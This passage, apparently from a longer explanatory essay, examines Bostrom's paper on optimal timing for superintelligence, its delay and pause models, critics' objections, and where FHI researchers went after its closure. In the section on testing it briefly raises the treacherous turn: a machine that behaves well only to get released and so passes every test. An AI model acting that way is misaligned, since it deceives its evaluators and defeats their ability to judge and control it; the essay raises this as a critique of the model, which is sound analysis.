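| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays are justified when the risk is high and falls slowly but steadily. A long wait is unnecessary if progress in reducing the risk is very fast, and usually pointless if it is very slow.

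Bostrom then refines the calculation. The 3 percent discount rate lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to 11.3. If life after the launch would also be twice as good as life now, the wait drops to 6.7 years. If people also value extra years less the more they already have, it rises to 8.4. He concludes that such changes don't overturn the basic result. That conclusion is fair for this example but not for every case. When the risk is 50 percent and safety research makes no progress, discounting alone changes the answer from launching at once to never launching.

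The assumed death rate deserves more attention than these refinements. Bostrom converts 40 remaining years of life into a constant 2.5 percent risk of dying each year. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8 percent of the world's population. Most people are young enough that they will probably survive the next decade, so far fewer would die during a ten-year wait than the model implies. At a death rate of 0.8 percent, the risk in the example would have to fall to about 6 percent before launching was best. The rate would rise as the same people aged, so the right threshold is between 6 and 19 percent. The model therefore overstates the case for hurrying, even for someone who cares only about people now alive.

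### When to pause

Bostrom advises developing AGI quickly, then being ready to pause briefly before putting it into full use, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system and use it in their work.

To model this, he assumes the risk falls at 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months, then 25 percent for one year, then 5 or 10 percent for five years, and 2 percent after that. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 10 percent a year until then. The best pause after it arrives is 3.6 months if the risk today is 20 percent, 1.3 years if it is 50 percent, and 3 years if it is 80 percent.

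The two shorter pauses end exactly when safety research slows down in his model, first after 0.3 years (3.6 months) and again after 1.3 years. The model thus favours a short pause largely because he assumes that fast progress will be brief. Nobody knows how long it would last. If researchers needed five years with a working system to make their most important discoveries, the same model would favour a much longer pause.

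When decision-makers can also hurry the arrival of AGI, doing so is often the best choice in the model. In the same scenario with a risk of 20 percent, the best plan is to skip the five years of preparation and pause for 1.3 years once AGI exists. This is the "swift to harbor" half of the advice, and it too depends on the early months with a real system being the most productive.

In another version, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, but researchers can test it. A system with a 30 percent chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 30 percent of the time. Testing improves the expected outcome in all eight scenarios Bostrom tried, sometimes because repeated passes allow an earlier launch and sometimes because failures delay it. However, the testing model does not account for the treacherous turn he had warned of in *Superintelligence*, since a machine that behaved well only to get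 released would pass every test.

Bostrom also considers who would impose a pause. He finds a pause by the leading company, which would use its lead to take extra precautions, relatively attractive because it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he thinks any such lead is now only a few months. A government moratorium could push research into the military, and an enforced international ban could become permanent. He is more open to a limited agreement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to check that the biggest computing centres are idle.

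His list of ways a pause could go wrong is much longer than his list of benefits. It includes secret projects, a recession, and a sudden leap in AI after the pause, because computers would have kept improving during it. All of these are possible, but he gives no probabilities, so the list cannot show that a pause would do more harm than good. He says that the analysis does not imply any particular policy.

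### What the calculation leaves out

The paper's largest omission is future generations. If they count, a small reduction in extinction risk can justify a very long delay, as Bostrom argued in 2003. He planned to include that perspective in the new paper but set it aside because of length. In the introduction to the LessWrong version, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that a follow-up "might never get done". He also leaves out what he calls arcane considerations, such as digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation.

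Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who had worked with Bostrom or defended him. Jan Kulveit, who was at FHI from 2018 to 2023, argued in the comments that the model leaves out much of what living people want, including happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end, and a world they can understand. He argued that a theory that counts only existing people should still count these wishes.

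Bostrom replied by pointing to the paper's argument that concern for children is roughly cancelled out by people's concern for their ageing parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch. He accepted that the wish for the world not to end needed a separate analysis. Kulveit's objection therefore stands, because a parent who would rather die at 80 than take a one in five chance of ending the human race isn't making a mistake about their own interests.

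Habryka, who had said in 2023 that he would rather see FHI close than have a director chosen for good public relations, was harsher. He compared the paper's moral starting point to that of a sociopath, and argued that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments in practice put their living citizens far ahead of people who might exist in the distant future. Habryka agreed, but said that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist.

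Habryka also complained that Bostrom states some conclusions as if they held on any moral view. In the conclusion, Bostrom calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this holds only if we ignore future generations. The abstract and introduction make the restriction plain, but a reader who remembers only the analogy will miss it. Bostrom also words one claim more strongly on his own website, where he writes that it "becomes clear" that people now alive would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon. In the LessWrong version, this only "becomes plausible".

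Kulveit expected people to quote the paper loosely to argue for speeding up AI, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible. An early post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), reproduced the abstract, including its person-affecting stance.

Another commenter objected that a launch in the model has only two outcomes, death or a long and healthy life. AI could also leave most people permanently at the mercy of whoever controlled it. If some of them would be better off dead, the acceptable risk is lower than the model's estimate, and neither discounting nor changing the death rate would correct for that.

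One section of the paper gives extra weight to the worst off. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a failed launch and less time to wait for a safer one, so putting them first would mean launching earlier. Bostrom rejects the opposing view that about 70 years make a full life, which would favour the young and a longer wait. He relies partly on a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would have given up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

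### Whether the events changed his emphasis

*Superintelligence* ended by calling the reduction of existential risk our principal moral priority, "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective". Twelve years later Bostrom was calculating how much risk of extinction to accept for the sake of people now alive. His subject has clearly changed, but he denied in 2024 that *Deep Utopia* reflected new optimism. "We can see the thing with more clarity now," he told Ough, "but there has been no fundamental shift in my thinking." When he wrote *Superintelligence*, it had seemed urgent to him to explore the dangers, and a detailed picture of the benefits could wait.

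That statement predates the timing paper, so it cannot be read as an endorsement of it. The paper is still consistent with the statement in several ways. Bostrom treats the probability of catastrophe as an open question and works through values from 1 to 99 percent, so he has not withdrawn the warning. He told Kulveit that he would not endorse the person-affecting view "all-things-considered", only as one part of a more complicated position. On his website, Bostrom says that he usually works this way, following one set of assumptions to its conclusion, and that readers who know only that paper mistake the conclusion for his overall opinion. He also complains there that people could have prepared for superintelligence in the years since the book but mostly spent them "on the couch munching potato chips".

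His interest in the harm done by delay is also much older than the scandal. In his 2002 paper on existential risks, he asked whether a long delay in reaching posthumanity might count as a disaster. In "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant" (2005), a dragon that eats thousands of people every day stands for death from ageing. Others in his circle were doing similar calculations before 2023. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and thanked Cotton-Barratt, then at FHI or just leaving it, for his help.

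One could still argue that the scandal influenced him, because Gebru and Torres had accused him of neglecting living people for the sake of imaginary future ones, and he then wrote a paper that counted only the living and gave special attention to the poor and the sick. But he cites neither of them, and it seems unlikely that he meant the paper to placate them, since it favours building AGI quickly and they oppose building it at all.

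Faster progress in AI is a better explanation. Bostrom told The London Standard in 2025 that "it's all happening now", as Al-Sibai reported. In 2014 superintelligence was a distant prospect, and nobody could do much about its timing. By 2026 governments were debating whether to slow AI down, and Yudkowsky and Soares had published a well-known case for a global ban. Somebody who had always wanted superintelligence to arrive eventually would naturally ask how long to wait. Far more people were also studying the dangers by then, so another paper from him on them would have added less.

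The closure may have affected how he works more than what he thinks. He no longer has an institute to run or a faculty to satisfy. Some of the people who might have improved his drafts no longer work near him, but they still read them. He thanks Ord, Sandberg and Cotton-Barratt for their comments in the timing paper, although Cotton-Barratt had resigned with a letter criticising Bostrom's management.

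### Where the researchers went

FHI's former staff are easier to trace than the effect of losing them. The people named in accounts of the closure left at very different times, and many had gone before anyone outside the Extropians list had heard of the email. Ough's article gives most of the details:

| Person or group | Left FHI | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Years before 2023 | Led alignment research at OpenAI, then moved to Anthropic |
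| AI governance team | 2021 | Centre for the Governance of AI |
| Toby Ord | 2024 | AI governance at the Oxford Martin School |
| Anders Sandberg | 2024 | Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research |
| Stuart Armstrong | No date given | Co-founded a start-up that aims to build safe AI |
| Eric Drexler | No date given | AI governance and strategy |

The closure cannot explain why Leike, the governance team, Cotton-Barratt (in 2021) or Tanya Singh (in 2022) left. Kulveit left in 2023, between the apology and the closure, and Ough does not say why. The biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink is the clearest case of someone leaving because of the email, since he cited Bostrom's behaviour when he resigned. Lewis Hammond was among those who had to leave because of the closure, which he learned about from the IT worker who came for his computer.

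By 2024, Oxford was closing what remained of a much larger institute. The Future of Humanity Institute's selection of its key papers includes nothing on AI safety after 2021 and only one item on AI governance after that year, an essay by Ord on the atomic bomb. The selection is not a full record, and it includes a 2023 paper on whether AI systems could be conscious. But the drop in AI safety and governance papers after 2021 fits the timing of the hiring freeze much better than that of the scandal.

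The institute's remaining staff kept working on the same questions. Ord stayed at Oxford, and the university's statement on the closure said that researchers elsewhere in the university would probably continue FHI's work. The institute's largest team had moved out of Oxford with the Centre for the Governance of AI before the worst of the decline, so the email and the closure did not break it up.

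The training posts are harder to replace. FHI ran a programme for young researchers, scholarships for doctoral students and a summer programme for undergraduates. Newcomers could spend a year or two on unusual questions without promising results. Two research scholars worked with the alignment researcher Owain Evans on a test of whether AI models give truthful answers, and major developers still used the test in 2024. Fin Moorhouse came through the same programme and commented on Bostrom's 2026 paper.

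Most of this loss also came before the closure. The 2020 freeze largely stopped FHI from taking on new research scholars, so the programme was already shrinking when Cotton-Barratt resigned from it. The closure removed the chance of restarting it. Bostrom's nonprofit can pay researchers, but it cannot award doctorates or give a young philosopher an Oxford post. GPI, the closest thing to a replacement in the same faculty, closed in 2025.

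Bostrom writes that FHI had "essentially served its purpose" because far more people now support the kind of work it was set up to do. He has an obvious interest in saying so, since he was the director when it closed, but the growth of AI safety research supports his claim about the amount of work. By Silva's figures, the yearly number of safety papers grew more than thirtyfold between 2020 and 2025, the same period in which FHI shrank and closed.

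Papers at AI conferences are mostly technical, though, and FHI specialised in finding subjects that did not yet have a field. Companies will pay for research on making their models safe, and governments will pay for research on how to regulate them, but neither has much reason to employ someone to look for dangers everyone has overlooked. The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*, which summarises Sandberg's history, said it was an open question whether FHI would have a successor. Bostrom's nonprofit continues his research, but nobody has yet rebuilt the group of 40 to 50 people who worked at FHI at its peak.
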